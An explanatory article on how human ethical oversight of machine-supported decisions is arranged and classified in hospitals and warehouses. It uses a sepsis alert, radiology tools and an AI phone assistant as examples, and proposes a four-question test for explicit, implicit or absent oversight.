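# Explicit ethical oversight in clinical and industrial human–machine systems

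## What is ethical oversight in a human–machine system?

A human–machine system consists of people and machines that together produce a decision or an action, along with the procedures that connect them. Examples include a hospital ward with a program that scores patients by risk and a warehouse where robots move goods while an operator watches a screen. Ethical oversight means the arrangements by which people examine a machine-supported decision for harm, fairness and respect for those affected, and can change it. Hospitals, engineers and regulators also use the phrase for other work. They also use terms such as "human in the loop", which describe a person's position in the system but not what that person's job is.

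### One alert and four questions

In December 2022, UC San Diego Health switched on a sepsis alert in two emergency departments. Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that kills about 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the alert works. Every hour, a neural network called COMPOSER uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, listing the main factors behind the score. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or work-up is already in progress, or that they will notify a physician immediately. Nurses chose the third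 answer for more than half of the alerts and closed about 5.9% without answering.

Task execution includes the program computing a score, a nurse looking at the patient and calling a physician, the physician ordering antibiotics, and someone giving them.

Decision authority is the recognised power to approve, change, stop or carry out a decision. At UC San Diego, the nurse held this authority over one step, whether to escalate to a physician. The hospital chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time.

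A person can be responsible for carrying out a task without having the authority to change it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described such a case in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A sepsis alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. By Hart's account, he had no power to choose another treatment himself, and the plan changed because a physician was nearby. The hospital would not comment on the case. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection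 Supervisor (EDPS) lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as a common misconception about oversight. Operators may also hesitate to intervene because they fear the consequences if the machine later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes responsibility from accountability in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, with or without a moral expectation. In that sense, many people are responsible for what follows a sepsis alert, including whoever set its threshold. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision afterwards and, if it went wrong, to provide remedy and act so that the next one goes better.

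Nurses tend to assume that this duty falls on them. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, the American Nurses Association holds that nurses remain accountable for outcomes when AI assists them. The paper also cites a finding that nurses are generally unsure who bears the ultimate responsibility. Critical care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* thought authority and accountability could not be separated. "We cannot blame AI," one of them said. This principle, though attractive, fits the San Diego alert poorly. The hospital set COMPOSER's threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, so the model will miss roughly one in five. The nurse had authority over the response to an alert but not over the threshold, and can hardly account for an alert that never appeared.

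Who pays is the question of liability, the legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. A consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable as the clinician of record, then wondered what would follow if the recommendation itself had been wrong: "Who is liable then? The hospital? The software company?" The answers to the four questions need not name the same person. A hospital might pay for an error that a nurse has to explain and an engineer helped to cause. Boussina and colleagues record who receives the alert and who decides on escalation, but not who answers for a patient whom the system misses. (Some philosophers argue that certain harms leave nobody who fits the conditions for responsibility, a "responsibility gap".)

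### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A person's place in such a system is usually described in relation to a loop. This was originally a control loop, a circuit in which the result of an action feeds back into the next one. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces "human in the loop" to American military engineering of the 1950s, where the human was a troublesome part of a missile fire-control system. Birmingham and Taylor wrote in 1954 that the behaviour required of the man should be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Monitoring for safety was a separate job from the start. Anderson and Fort argue that this tension has remained in the vocabulary ever since, which describes the human sometimes as a component and sometimes as an overseer.

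The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, name three approaches to oversight. Human in the loop is the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a text by the same group, calls this "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human on the loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor its operation. Human in command is the broader "capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its social and ethical effects, and to decide when and whether to use it. A hospital comes close to human in command when it appoints clinical owners who can stop the use of a model that behaves abnormally, as in the length-of-stay prediction project in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025).

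These definitions do not sort cases reliably. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) describe an AI system that predicts safety risks in clinical trials and a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects each of its recommendations. They call this "human in command". Many readers would call it "human in the loop", and the 2019 wording does not determine which label is correct.

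*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot generate an effective output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override it. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. An older scale of automation, which they cite, has a level at which the computer acts if the human approves and, just above it, a level at which the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Moving from the first level to the second is a small step towards automation on that scale, but it changes the person's causal role from constitutive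 to corrective, because doing nothing now allows the action instead of stopping it.

By this test, the researcher in the clinical-trial example is in the loop if nothing happens without approval. A compulsory sign-off also counts as a gate, even when people give it routinely.

The answer also depends on which process is meant. COMPOSER computes its scores whatever the nurse does, but the nurse must send the message that passes the alert to the physician, so the nurse is a gate for escalation. The nurse is not strictly necessary for treatment as a whole, since a physician may suspect sepsis unprompted. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car whose driver must confirm each lane change and can override the choice of route, but has no time to intervene in emergency braking. One person can therefore hold several positions at once, so a statement that a system "has a human in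 the loop" is incomplete unless it names the decision.

Baum and Laux then divide the on-the-loop role by when the correction can take effect:

- *Synchronous* oversight can change the output at hand before it takes effect. Their industrial example of an on-the-loop human is a safety operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. Elapsed time is not what matters. If a system holds its decisions until someone has reviewed the day's batch, the review is still synchronous.
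- *Asynchronous* oversight comes after the decision and changes later ones. At UC San Diego the team checks every two weeks how many sepsis cases the model catches and how many of its alerts are right, and has a plan to retrain it if performance falls below set limits.
- *Anticipatory* oversight sets the bounds in advance. The score threshold is an example, and so is the rule that silences the alert for 8 hours after a nurse answers "no infection suspected". Baum and Laux add a condition here: people must be able to revisit the bounds in the light of how the system behaves. Otherwise the choice is ordinary design.

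Only synchronous oversight can help the current patient. If a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert, the 8-hour alert silence begins. A review two weeks later may improve the rule, but it comes too late for that patient.

The taxonomy has no separate category for human in command. It deals with systems in operation, so a hospital's power to adjust a running model counts as asynchronous or anticipatory oversight. The 2019 term is still useful for the decision not to buy the model at all, which the taxonomy doesn't cover.

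The distinction between gate and switch matters in practice because industry expects to move from one to the other. Almost all interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to human on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows. Researchers have also begun to adopt the causal definitions, for example in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of how interfaces support people who oversee AI.

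### Three activities under one name

When a hospital says its AI has "ethical oversight", it may mean any of three things. The San Diego project had at least two of them.

The university's institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, approved the research study and waived informed consent. A second committee, which reviews quality-improvement work, also approved it. In biomedical science, "ethical oversight" ordinarily means this kind of committee approval, and *EthicAlly* (2025) uses the term that way. Such a committee judges whether researchers may run a study on the proposed terms. It is not present when a nurse receives an alert, and a hospital that buys a finished product and does no research on it may never need the committee's approval.

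The project also had technical safety supervision. Before launch, physicians reviewed the model's outputs in a silent trial, with no alerts sent to the nurses. After launch, a dashboard tracked whether the input data stayed within expected limits, and the fortnightly checks measured accuracy. This supervision protects patients from the harm a model would do if it deteriorated unnoticed, but it covers only whether the system performs as specified.

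Ethical judgement about a system in use means deciding whether its performance is acceptable for the people it affects, and only this activity fits the definition given at the start. The San Diego figures show how it differs from technical judgement. In earlier testing at the chosen threshold, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, and the rest concerned patients who did not have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues estimate that mortality among sepsis patients fell to 9.5%, against an expected 11.4%, though the study was not randomised and the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. They state that they did not evaluate the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, such as harm from unneeded antibiotics. Someone has to judge whether the gain for one group justifies possible, unmeasured harm to the other, and whether the alert works equally well for patients of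 different backgrounds. An accuracy dashboard can supply evidence for these judgements, but the person making them also needs the power to act on them.

The line between technical and ethical work is not sharp, and the same person may do both. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say human oversight includes both spotting failures and inaccurate outputs and "making normative judgments about justice and fairness". They also insist that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They observe that what oversight should entail is "typically unspecified".

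### Why the position does not show the task

Putting a human in the loop does not provide that missing specification. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine kinds of role that a human in an algorithmic decision might play. Some humans are there to correct errors or bias, some to protect the dignity of the person affected, some to be accountable, some to add friction, and some merely as a "warm body". People in all these roles could have the same position and use the same controls. The phrase "human in the loop" also has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses train the model.

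According to Baum and Laux, someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without thought is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They reserve the word "overseer" for a person on the loop who is prepared and able to reduce risk substantially by monitoring the system and intervening. This is narrower than the definition at the start, which can include a nurse who must approve each decision and also judges it. Baum and Laux allow that one person can hold both roles, but warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it.

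The three answers on the San Diego alert, for example, cover infection, work already under way and calling a physician. None lets the nurse record the objection that Hart raised in Nevada, that the standard treatment would hurt this particular patient. A nurse with that worry could choose to notify the physician and explain by message or in person, and a good nurse probably would. But the screen does not prompt the nurse to explain, and a record of the click would look the same whether or not the nurse did.

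One has to look for a description of a person's job to learn what they are supposed to judge. According to pharmaceutical manufacturing guidance quoted in *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, on a compliance website, when a model informs a human operator's decision, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibilities.

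## When is oversight explicit, implicit or absent?

Ethical oversight is explicit when the description of a person's job in it is complete, implicit when the description is partial, and absent when there is none. No published review appears to use these three labels, so there are no established definitions or counts, and the criteria below are a working classification.

Reviews on related subjects use different measures. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* sorts 58 sources by the ethical risks they discuss, not counting passing keyword mentions. *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* found that fewer than two-thirds of articles discussed human oversight. Both reviews record what authors discuss, and an author can discuss oversight at length without describing any actual oversight. *Ethics of AI in healthcare* included only articles that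 mention AI together with human input or oversight, so its sample cannot show how often oversight is missing.

The closest match to explicit ethical oversight is a proposal in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which argues that human oversight in hospitals should be "specified rather than presumed". Institutions would define who reviews a machine-supported decision and when, what information the reviewer gets, how much room they have for independent judgement, what authority they have to override the decision, and how they document the review. Patients and clinicians should also be able to identify who remains answerable. Liu and Liu have not tested these conditions. The conditions also do not include which ethical matters the reviewer should judge, so a purely technical check would meet them.

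### Four questions

The test used here keeps most of their list and adds the missing item:

- Who reviews the decision? The answer can be a named person or a role, such as the nurse assigned to the patient.
- What ethical matters do they judge? The description must mention at least one kind of harm, unfairness or disrespect. "Checks the output for accuracy" is not enough.
- When can they intervene, and with what power?
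- Who answers after harm, by explaining the decision and providing a remedy?

Oversight is explicit if a description answers all four questions. It is implicit if the description doesn't answer all four, but a professional is present or a general duty applies, so one could infer that somebody will look out for the people affected. It is absent if there is no stated arrangement and no such professional or duty.

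The labels apply to one decision at a time, because the same nurse may have full power over one step and none over the next. A general duty of care counts here only if it falls on someone who learns of the decision and could act on it. Otherwise no hospital system could lack oversight, since almost everyone who works in a hospital owes patients some duty of care.

For many systems, only some of the four questions have answers. The published account of the San Diego sepsis alert, for instance, covers the first and third but not the second or fourth. The right code is "implicit, two of four", with the two answers written out. Calling three out of four "mostly explicit" would hide which answer is missing, and a reviewer with every power but no stated grounds is in a very different position from one with clear grounds and no power. Liu and Liu's five-question test for hospital AI likewise does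 not let strength on one question offset failure on another.

Answering only the fourth question does not amount to oversight. If a manufacturer accepts liability for an unattended machine and nobody examines what the machine does, an injured person knows whom to approach, but oversight is absent.

The reverse gap, where people review a decision but nobody answers for it, is common enough that Liu and Liu coined the term "unclaimed decision" for it. An unclaimed decision is a consequential choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that no actor clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The threshold of a sepsis alert could easily be one. A committee may set it, engineers may monitor it and a manager may have the power to change it, while no one has the job of explaining to patients why the hospital accepts the number of cases the alert misses.

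### One alert described in three ways

Take an invented hospital where a program scores every ward patient for sepsis each hour and acts when the score passes a threshold. Its policy might read in any of these ways:

*Description A.* The nurse assigned to the patient reviews each alert within 15 minutes, before treatment starts. The nurse judges whether the standard treatment could injure this patient and whether the patient has refused it. The nurse can hold the treatment order and call the physician on duty, who decides. If a patient comes to harm, the medical director explains what happened and arranges a remedy.

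*Description B.* The alert supports clinical judgement and does not replace it. A registered nurse is on duty on every ward at all times.

*Description C.* When a patient's score passes the threshold, the program orders blood tests and moves the patient up the list for an intensive-care bed. Staff do not see the score or the reason for the move. The hospital has assigned nobody to check these decisions, before or afterwards.

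| Question | Description A | Description B | Description C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | The assigned nurse | Presumably the nurse on duty | Nobody |
| What ethical matters? | Injury from treatment; the patient's refusal | Left to "clinical judgement" | None |
| When, and with what power? | Within 15 minutes; can hold the order and call a physician | Not stated | None |
| Who answers after harm? | The medical director | Presumably the nurse or physician | Nobody |
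| Code | Explicit | Implicit | Absent |

Under description A, a nurse who feared that fluids would end up in a patient's lungs, as Adam Hart did in Nevada, would have explicit authority to hold the order. The description covers harm and respect but not fairness, so a coder (a person who reads sources and assigns the labels) should record which matters it includes. It also gives the nurse power over one order but not over the program. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends that overseers have the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system. Whether to keep the alert running is a separate decision that needs its own four answers.

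A good ward might work well under Description B, but Hart was also a registered nurse on duty, and his presence did not settle whether he could refuse. Organisations may have reasons to say no more than Description B does. For example, *Humanwashing* (2026) explains that a regulation excluding systems in which a human plays a role creates an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop and say nothing more.

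In Description C, the person who draws the blood has a duty to do it safely. That duty does not cover the program's decision to order the test or to reorder the list, because the person never learns why the program made either decision.

### A signature and a stop button

Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to sign every report that a program drafts, and the work list leaves about 20 seconds for each. The requirement establishes who reviews each report and when, and the radiologist can presumably refuse to sign. It does not specify what to look for besides errors. It may imply that the signer is responsible for the report, but it does not state this. The oversight is therefore coded as implicit, and would be even if the radiologist had an hour for each report.

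A written policy is harder to code if it answers all four questions but the radiologist still has only 20 seconds. If the policy itself sets that limit, the radiologist cannot use the power it grants, so the third question has no usable answer and the code is implicit. If the limit comes from short staffing and appears nowhere in the policy, the code is explicit, and the coder should record separately that signers have no time to read. A hospital can therefore get the better label by leaving its workload out of its policy. However, letting coders guess at working conditions that the policy does not mention would make the label less reliable and no more accurate.

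Suppose a warehouse sorting robot has a red button, and a notice beside it says that any worker may stop the robot at any time. The notice states who may intervene and what they may do, but not the grounds for pressing the button or who is accountable if the robot hurts someone. This is implicit oversight, which provides two of the four answers and rests on a general duty to prevent injury.

The missing grounds hardly matter when the danger is obvious, because almost anyone would press the button if the arm swung towards a colleague. But a worker who notices that the program sends the heaviest loads to the same two people on every shift cannot tell from the notice whether unfairness is a reason to stop the robot, and may have to account for the lost output after a wrong guess. If the warehouse added "press if anyone is at risk of injury" and named a manager accountable for injuries, oversight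 would become explicit for harm but not for fairness.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, use a stop button as an example of an item on an auditor's checklist. An auditor could accurately tick that item for this warehouse, but the worker with the unevenly shared loads would be no better informed.

### Why silence is not absence

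Descriptions A, B and C all contain some information about who reviews the alert. A journal article on the same alert might report only that the program caught 80% of sepsis cases in testing, so a reader could not tell which description fits the hospital. The correct code for that article is "unreported", which is separate from the other three codes because it describes the source rather than the hospital. The code "absent" requires evidence, such as a statement that nobody reviews the orders.

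In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Nursing for Noncommunicable Chronic Diseases*, Miao, Zhang and Bao (2026) reviewed 43 studies of AI in nursing for conditions such as cancer and diabetes. Under the heading of ethical oversight, they counted approval by an ethics committee. Twenty-eight studies reported approval, five stated that they did not need it, and ten did not mention it, so the count does not show whether those ten had approval.

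The ten silent studies may have had approval and failed to mention it, may not have needed it, or may have gone ahead without it. The number of studies that lacked a required approval could therefore be anything from zero to ten. Miao and colleagues keep the three groups apart when they first report them. Later, though, they list "ethical oversight and privacy" as a barrier in 18 studies, and that total includes all ten silent studies and even the five that needed no approval. Their conclusion that gaps persist in ethical oversight may be right, but silence in a publication is weak evidence for it. (Their own review states that it needed no ethics approval, because it analysed published literature. By the method of their barrier table, it would count as a study with a barrier.)

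Committee approval is also a different activity from the one the four questions address. In a separate table, Miao and colleagues classify how people and machines worked together. Only five studies fall under "hybrid automation–human oversight", and that category does not record what the humans judged or what they could change. The other 38 studies can't be assumed to lack oversight either. Twenty-two of them involved technology-assisted decision-making, in which a nurse or physician may well have reviewed every output. In addition, 32 of the 43 studies had not gone beyond proof of concept or technical validation, so many of the tools may not yet have influenced patient care.

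The same problem appears in larger collections of documents. Liu and Liu cite a review of 1,012 summaries of medical devices published by the US Food and Drug Administration, which had a mean transparency score of 3.3 out of 17. About 56% of the devices in a separate set of 903 had a reported clinical performance study. Liu and Liu caution that such figures concern public reporting, and that unreported evaluations may have taken place.

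A researcher who counted every system with no reported oversight as having none would get a large but poorly supported number. A sceptic could reply that an organisation with good oversight has every reason to publish it. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, think one has to be sceptical of organisations' claims unless they publish, for instance, the membership and terms of reference of their ethics boards, along with evidence of good practice. That is sound advice for someone deciding whether to trust a company, and a regulator may reasonably place the burden of proof on the company, but a count of systems that lack oversight needs evidence that it is absent.

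### Moor's implicit and explicit agents

In machine ethics, the words "implicit" and "explicit" already have another meaning. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines into four kinds:

- Ethical impact agents have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine that checks the customer's balance and limits daily withdrawals is one.
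- Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's illustration is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The oversight labels depend on what the people around a machine have arranged to do, so they are independent of Moor's classes, which depend on how the machine works. In the invented sepsis alert example, the program computes its score in the same way under descriptions A, B and C, so its Moor class stays the same while the oversight changes from explicit to absent.

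Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, judges that most current AI applications are best seen as implicit agents, because their moral behaviour consists of safety constraints that designers have hard-coded. A hospital or factory that runs an implicit agent may still oversee it explicitly, or not at all.

An explicit agent would not make human oversight explicit either. A robot could weigh principles carefully while nobody was assigned to review its conclusions. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) makes the related point that whoever builds or uses these machines has to make sure they reason ethically, because the machines are not full moral agents. The machine's own reasoning therefore cannot settle who is accountable after harm occurs.

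### Would two coders agree?

A classification is of little use if two careful readers of the same document assign different labels. Nobody has measured how well readers agree when they apply the four questions. Miao and colleagues report good agreement between their reviewers, but on which studies to include, not on how to code oversight. Experience with other coding schemes suggests where difficulties would arise.

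The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term in kappa depends on how often each coder uses each label, so similar rates of agreement can produce very different kappas. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), two reviewers sorted 262 papers on the validation of AI agents by topic. They agreed on 86.3%, and kappa was 0.81. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether human reviewers' comments on scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7%, but kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply chance agreement of about 27% in the first study and 83% in the second. When nearly every item gets the same label, two people can agree most of the time without showing that they can tell the labels apart.

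Oversight coding could easily have this problem, since many publications may not mention oversight and both coders would mark them unreported. A review should therefore report both raw agreement and kappa, and show which labels the coders confused. Kappa alone can mislead in the other direction. For the comments just mentioned, Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.81.

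Most disagreements between coders would probably be about whether oversight is explicit or implicit. For example, they may differ on whether "clinical judgement" answers the question about ethical matters. Coders in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) similarly disagreed when they used a five-level scale to rate how much people delegated to AI. They gave the same rating in only half of the cases, but never differed by more than one level. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for such small differences.

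That credit makes no sense for the unreported code, which isn't a step on a scale from explicit to absent. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of university policies on generative AI, had the same issue with its "Indeterminate" category. It used unweighted kappa because that category represented a missing answer, not a degree of severity. Its second coder worked without AI assistance and could not see the first coder's classifications, which is a good model for oversight coding too.

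Coders also need a rule for doubtful cases. The codebook in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has one: "prefer the lower score unless the criterion is explicitly evidenced". It also requires a short justification for each code. The rule works well for choosing between explicit and implicit, because coders should not supply an answer that isn't in the text. It fails at the bottom of the scale, where coders would record oversight as absent when the text merely doesn't mention it. They should code doubtful cases there as unreported. If coders answered the four questions separately, recorded the sentence that supports each answer, and only then derived the label, a second reader could also see exactly where they disagree.

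### Paperwork and practice

Perfect agreement between coders would not show that anyone on the ward follows the policy. Oversight would still be explicit at a hospital that copied description A from a template, filed it and carried on as before.

Langer and colleagues object that checklists in general may lead auditors to assume compliance when the oversight does not work. They add that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, especially if an organisation writes its justification afterwards. Coders can guard against late justifications by noting when an organisation wrote its description and preferring one that predates any incident. Langer and colleagues propose testing whether oversight works by having overseers monitor a system for a set period and measuring whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Such tests are expensive, and the results may not apply in another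 setting.

The practical answer is to keep one record of whether an organisation has defined and documented its oversight, and another of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists separate checks for each. Evidence for the second record can come from ordinary use. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends studying what reviewers do with AI outputs, including their edits, overrides and rejections. Logs of these actions show whether people ever change a decision, but seldom why. Direct observation can reveal some of the reasons. *Redefining intelligence*, for example, draws on anthropological fieldwork in hospitals to examine the clinician who "formally functions as human overseer of the AI".

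The written description is still worth coding because it provides a standard for judging the logs. If the logs show that nurses typically respond after 40 minutes, they are breaching the 15-minute rule in description A, whereas description B sets no limit for deciding whether 40 minutes is too long. The labels do not rank systems by safety. An experienced nurse working under description B, with time to think and a physician who listens, may protect patients better than an exhausted one working under description A.

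## How is oversight arranged in clinical systems?

Most published research on how clinicians work with AI is about diagnosis. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed empirical studies from January 2015 to October 2025 in which people and AI worked together on a healthcare task. Of the 140 studies they included from 17,463 records, 88 concerned diagnosis, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work such as coding and note-taking, with a few studies in more than one group. They excluded AI that ran without any human input, so their review can't show how often hospitals use such systems.

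Four arrangements recur in this literature. A program gives a second reading of an image, an alert starts a treatment protocol, a professional signs a draft that a program wrote, or a program acts by itself and a person reviews only some of the cases. The labels below (explicit, implicit, absent or unreported) are based on published accounts of each system, which may leave out oversight described in a hospital's own policy.

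### Second readings of images

An emergency radiologist often has to decide quickly whether a head scan shows bleeding inside the skull. With AI as a second reader, the radiologist examines the scan first, the program then marks any suspected bleeding, and the radiologist compares the two readings and writes the report. Strong and colleagues cite a prospective multicentre study in which AI support for finding such bleeds worked best in this role. In other studies, the program goes first and highlights regions for the clinician to check.

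The radiologist is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no report exists until the radiologist writes it. If the radiologist rejects a mark, the program's finding does not reach the patient. The review by Strong and colleagues includes 13 papers whose position is that the clinician remains responsible even when AI improves performance. That is an opinion about who should be responsible, and it does not establish that any hospital has assigned someone to explain a missed bleed to a family. The oversight is implicit, and two of the four questions have answers. The radiologist reviews the scan and makes the final decision, but nobody has stated which ethical matters to judge or who is answerable after harm.

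Some ethical matters are hard to judge when reading one scan at a time. For example, a radiologist is unlikely to notice if the program misses bleeds more often in one group of patients, because that would require comparing results across many patients.

Other image programs sort the radiologist's work list. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists an approved device, qXR, that triages chest X-rays for a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. If a radiologist still reads every X-ray, the diagnosis still needs the radiologist's approval, but the order of the list can take effect without anyone approving it. If the program misses a collapsed lung, the patient may wait longer, and the radiologist finds out only on reaching that image. The device listing does not report who, if anyone, reviews the order.

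### Alerts that start a protocol

The review by Strong and colleagues includes a sepsis system built into a hospital's electronic health record. When the system identified a patient at risk, it displayed an alert recommending best practice. Staff then completed a screening and could start the sepsis protocol, a standard set of tests and treatments. The evaluators measured how many alerts led to action, how often staff completed the screening and started the protocol, and the risk-adjusted death rate among sepsis patients.

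Staff could stop the process by not starting the protocol. The review names nobody who has the power to switch off the alert itself or who is accountable if the protocol injures a patient. This is implicit oversight, again with two of the four questions answered.

The ratio of actions to alerts is a poor measure of ethical oversight because it rises when staff follow more alerts, including wrong ones. A simple count could record Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids in Nevada as an alert without the recommended action. To learn from such cases, a hospital would have to record the reasons for refusals and have someone read them.

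Some alerts prompt clinicians to talk with patients about their illness and wishes. Peerawong, Phenwan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies in *Exploring the application of Artificial Intelligence in palliative care*, including a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. In the trial, a model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying, and clinicians received prompts to have these conversations. The odds of a documented conversation roughly doubled, and the odds of systemic cancer treatment at the end of life fell by about three-quarters.

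Here too, the clinician can ignore the program's prompt, but the possible harm is different from that of a sepsis alert. Peerawong and colleagues warn that a false positive can cause distress or a premature discussion of palliative care. Whether less treatment near death is a good result also depends on what each patient wanted, which a count of treatments does not measure. They found that none of the 15 studies reported a formal ethical review of the AI component or an accountability mechanism, though they infer that ordinary research ethics committees had approved the studies. Oversight in the trial is implicit because a clinician can decline the prompt, but the review identifies no one who would be accountable if a prompt caused harm.

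### Drafts that a professional signs

In all 11 administrative studies in the review by Strong and colleagues, the program proposed diagnosis codes, drafted a note or transcript, or compiled a patient's history, and a clinician, coder or pharmacist reviewed the result and signed off on it.

One of these studies followed clinical documentation integrity specialists, who check that a patient's record is complete and supports the codes that the hospital assigns. Their software read the record and suggested codes. The specialists treated these suggestions as a "rough draft", which they checked and corrected in several rounds, and they kept full responsibility for the result. This account identifies who is responsible more clearly than those of the head scans or the sepsis alert. However, the responsibility is for accurate codes. The account mentions no remedy for patients affected by a wrong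 code and no ethical matters that the specialists should consider, so the oversight is implicit.

Strong and colleagues warn that signing off on drafts can create unmeasured verification work and can turn into passive checking. Only three of the 11 studies measured efficiency objectively, for example by the time spent on coding or documentation.

Nurses also use general-purpose AI on their own initiative to write drafts. In interviews for *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, nurses described giving the AI routine text work, such as slides and literature searches, while keeping clinical interpretation and final decisions for themselves. They treated its output as provisional and checked it against professional evidence and the patient's circumstances. This oversight is also implicit, because these good habits appear to be the nurses' own and a colleague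 in a hurry could skip them without breaking any stated rule.

### A phone call that a nurse attests

In one heart clinic, the program has already spoken to the patient by the time a nurse signs the record. This is one of the few live systems described by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, whose scoping review covers 28 reports. "Agentic" has no settled meaning, so the reviewers set three criteria of their own:

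- The system pursues a goal through more than one action.
- Information that it obtains while running changes what it does next.
- Depending on that information, it uses an outside tool or source, changes something in its environment, or hands the task to someone else.

Thirteen reports met all three criteria, 11 lacked at least one, and four gave too little information to decide. Of the 13, only two evaluated live work between nurses and AI. Among the others, four were about robots and involved neither nurses nor patients, and several were about systems that researchers had tested only on old records or simulated cases.

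The phone calls are one of the two live systems. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai’s latest AI assistant*, the cardiac catheterisation laboratory at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York uses an AI assistant named Sofiya to phone patients before stenting procedures. El Arab and colleagues describe the workflow, which runs as follows:

1. The system phones the patient, and redials if nobody answers.
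2. It gives approved instructions and collects the patient's replies. The hospital prohibits it from giving advice on medication.
3. If the patient raises a concern that meets set criteria, the system passes it to a nurse, who deals with it.
4. A registered nurse reviews every call and attests the report, and nurses phone patients back where necessary.

*Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling*, presented at a conference by Kini and Vengrenyuk, evaluated 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients. In the pilot, 110 calls (13.6%) were not completed, 48 because of errors in the AI system and 62 because of patient-related issues. The system improved during the pilot, and its weekly completion rate exceeded 90% in the last month. In the second phase of the evaluation, 24 of 800 calls had a reliability problem and 21 had a technical error.

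The nurse must attest to the report before it goes forward, but sees the transcript only after the patient has hung up. If the system misheard an answer or gave the patient a wrong instruction, the nurse can still phone back before the procedure. The review therefore comes in time to prevent most harm, provided that the nurse notices the problem and the patient picks up. The ban on medication advice, by contrast, is anticipatory oversight. It keeps the program out of one kind of risky conversation altogether, so it does not depend on anyone's attention during the call.

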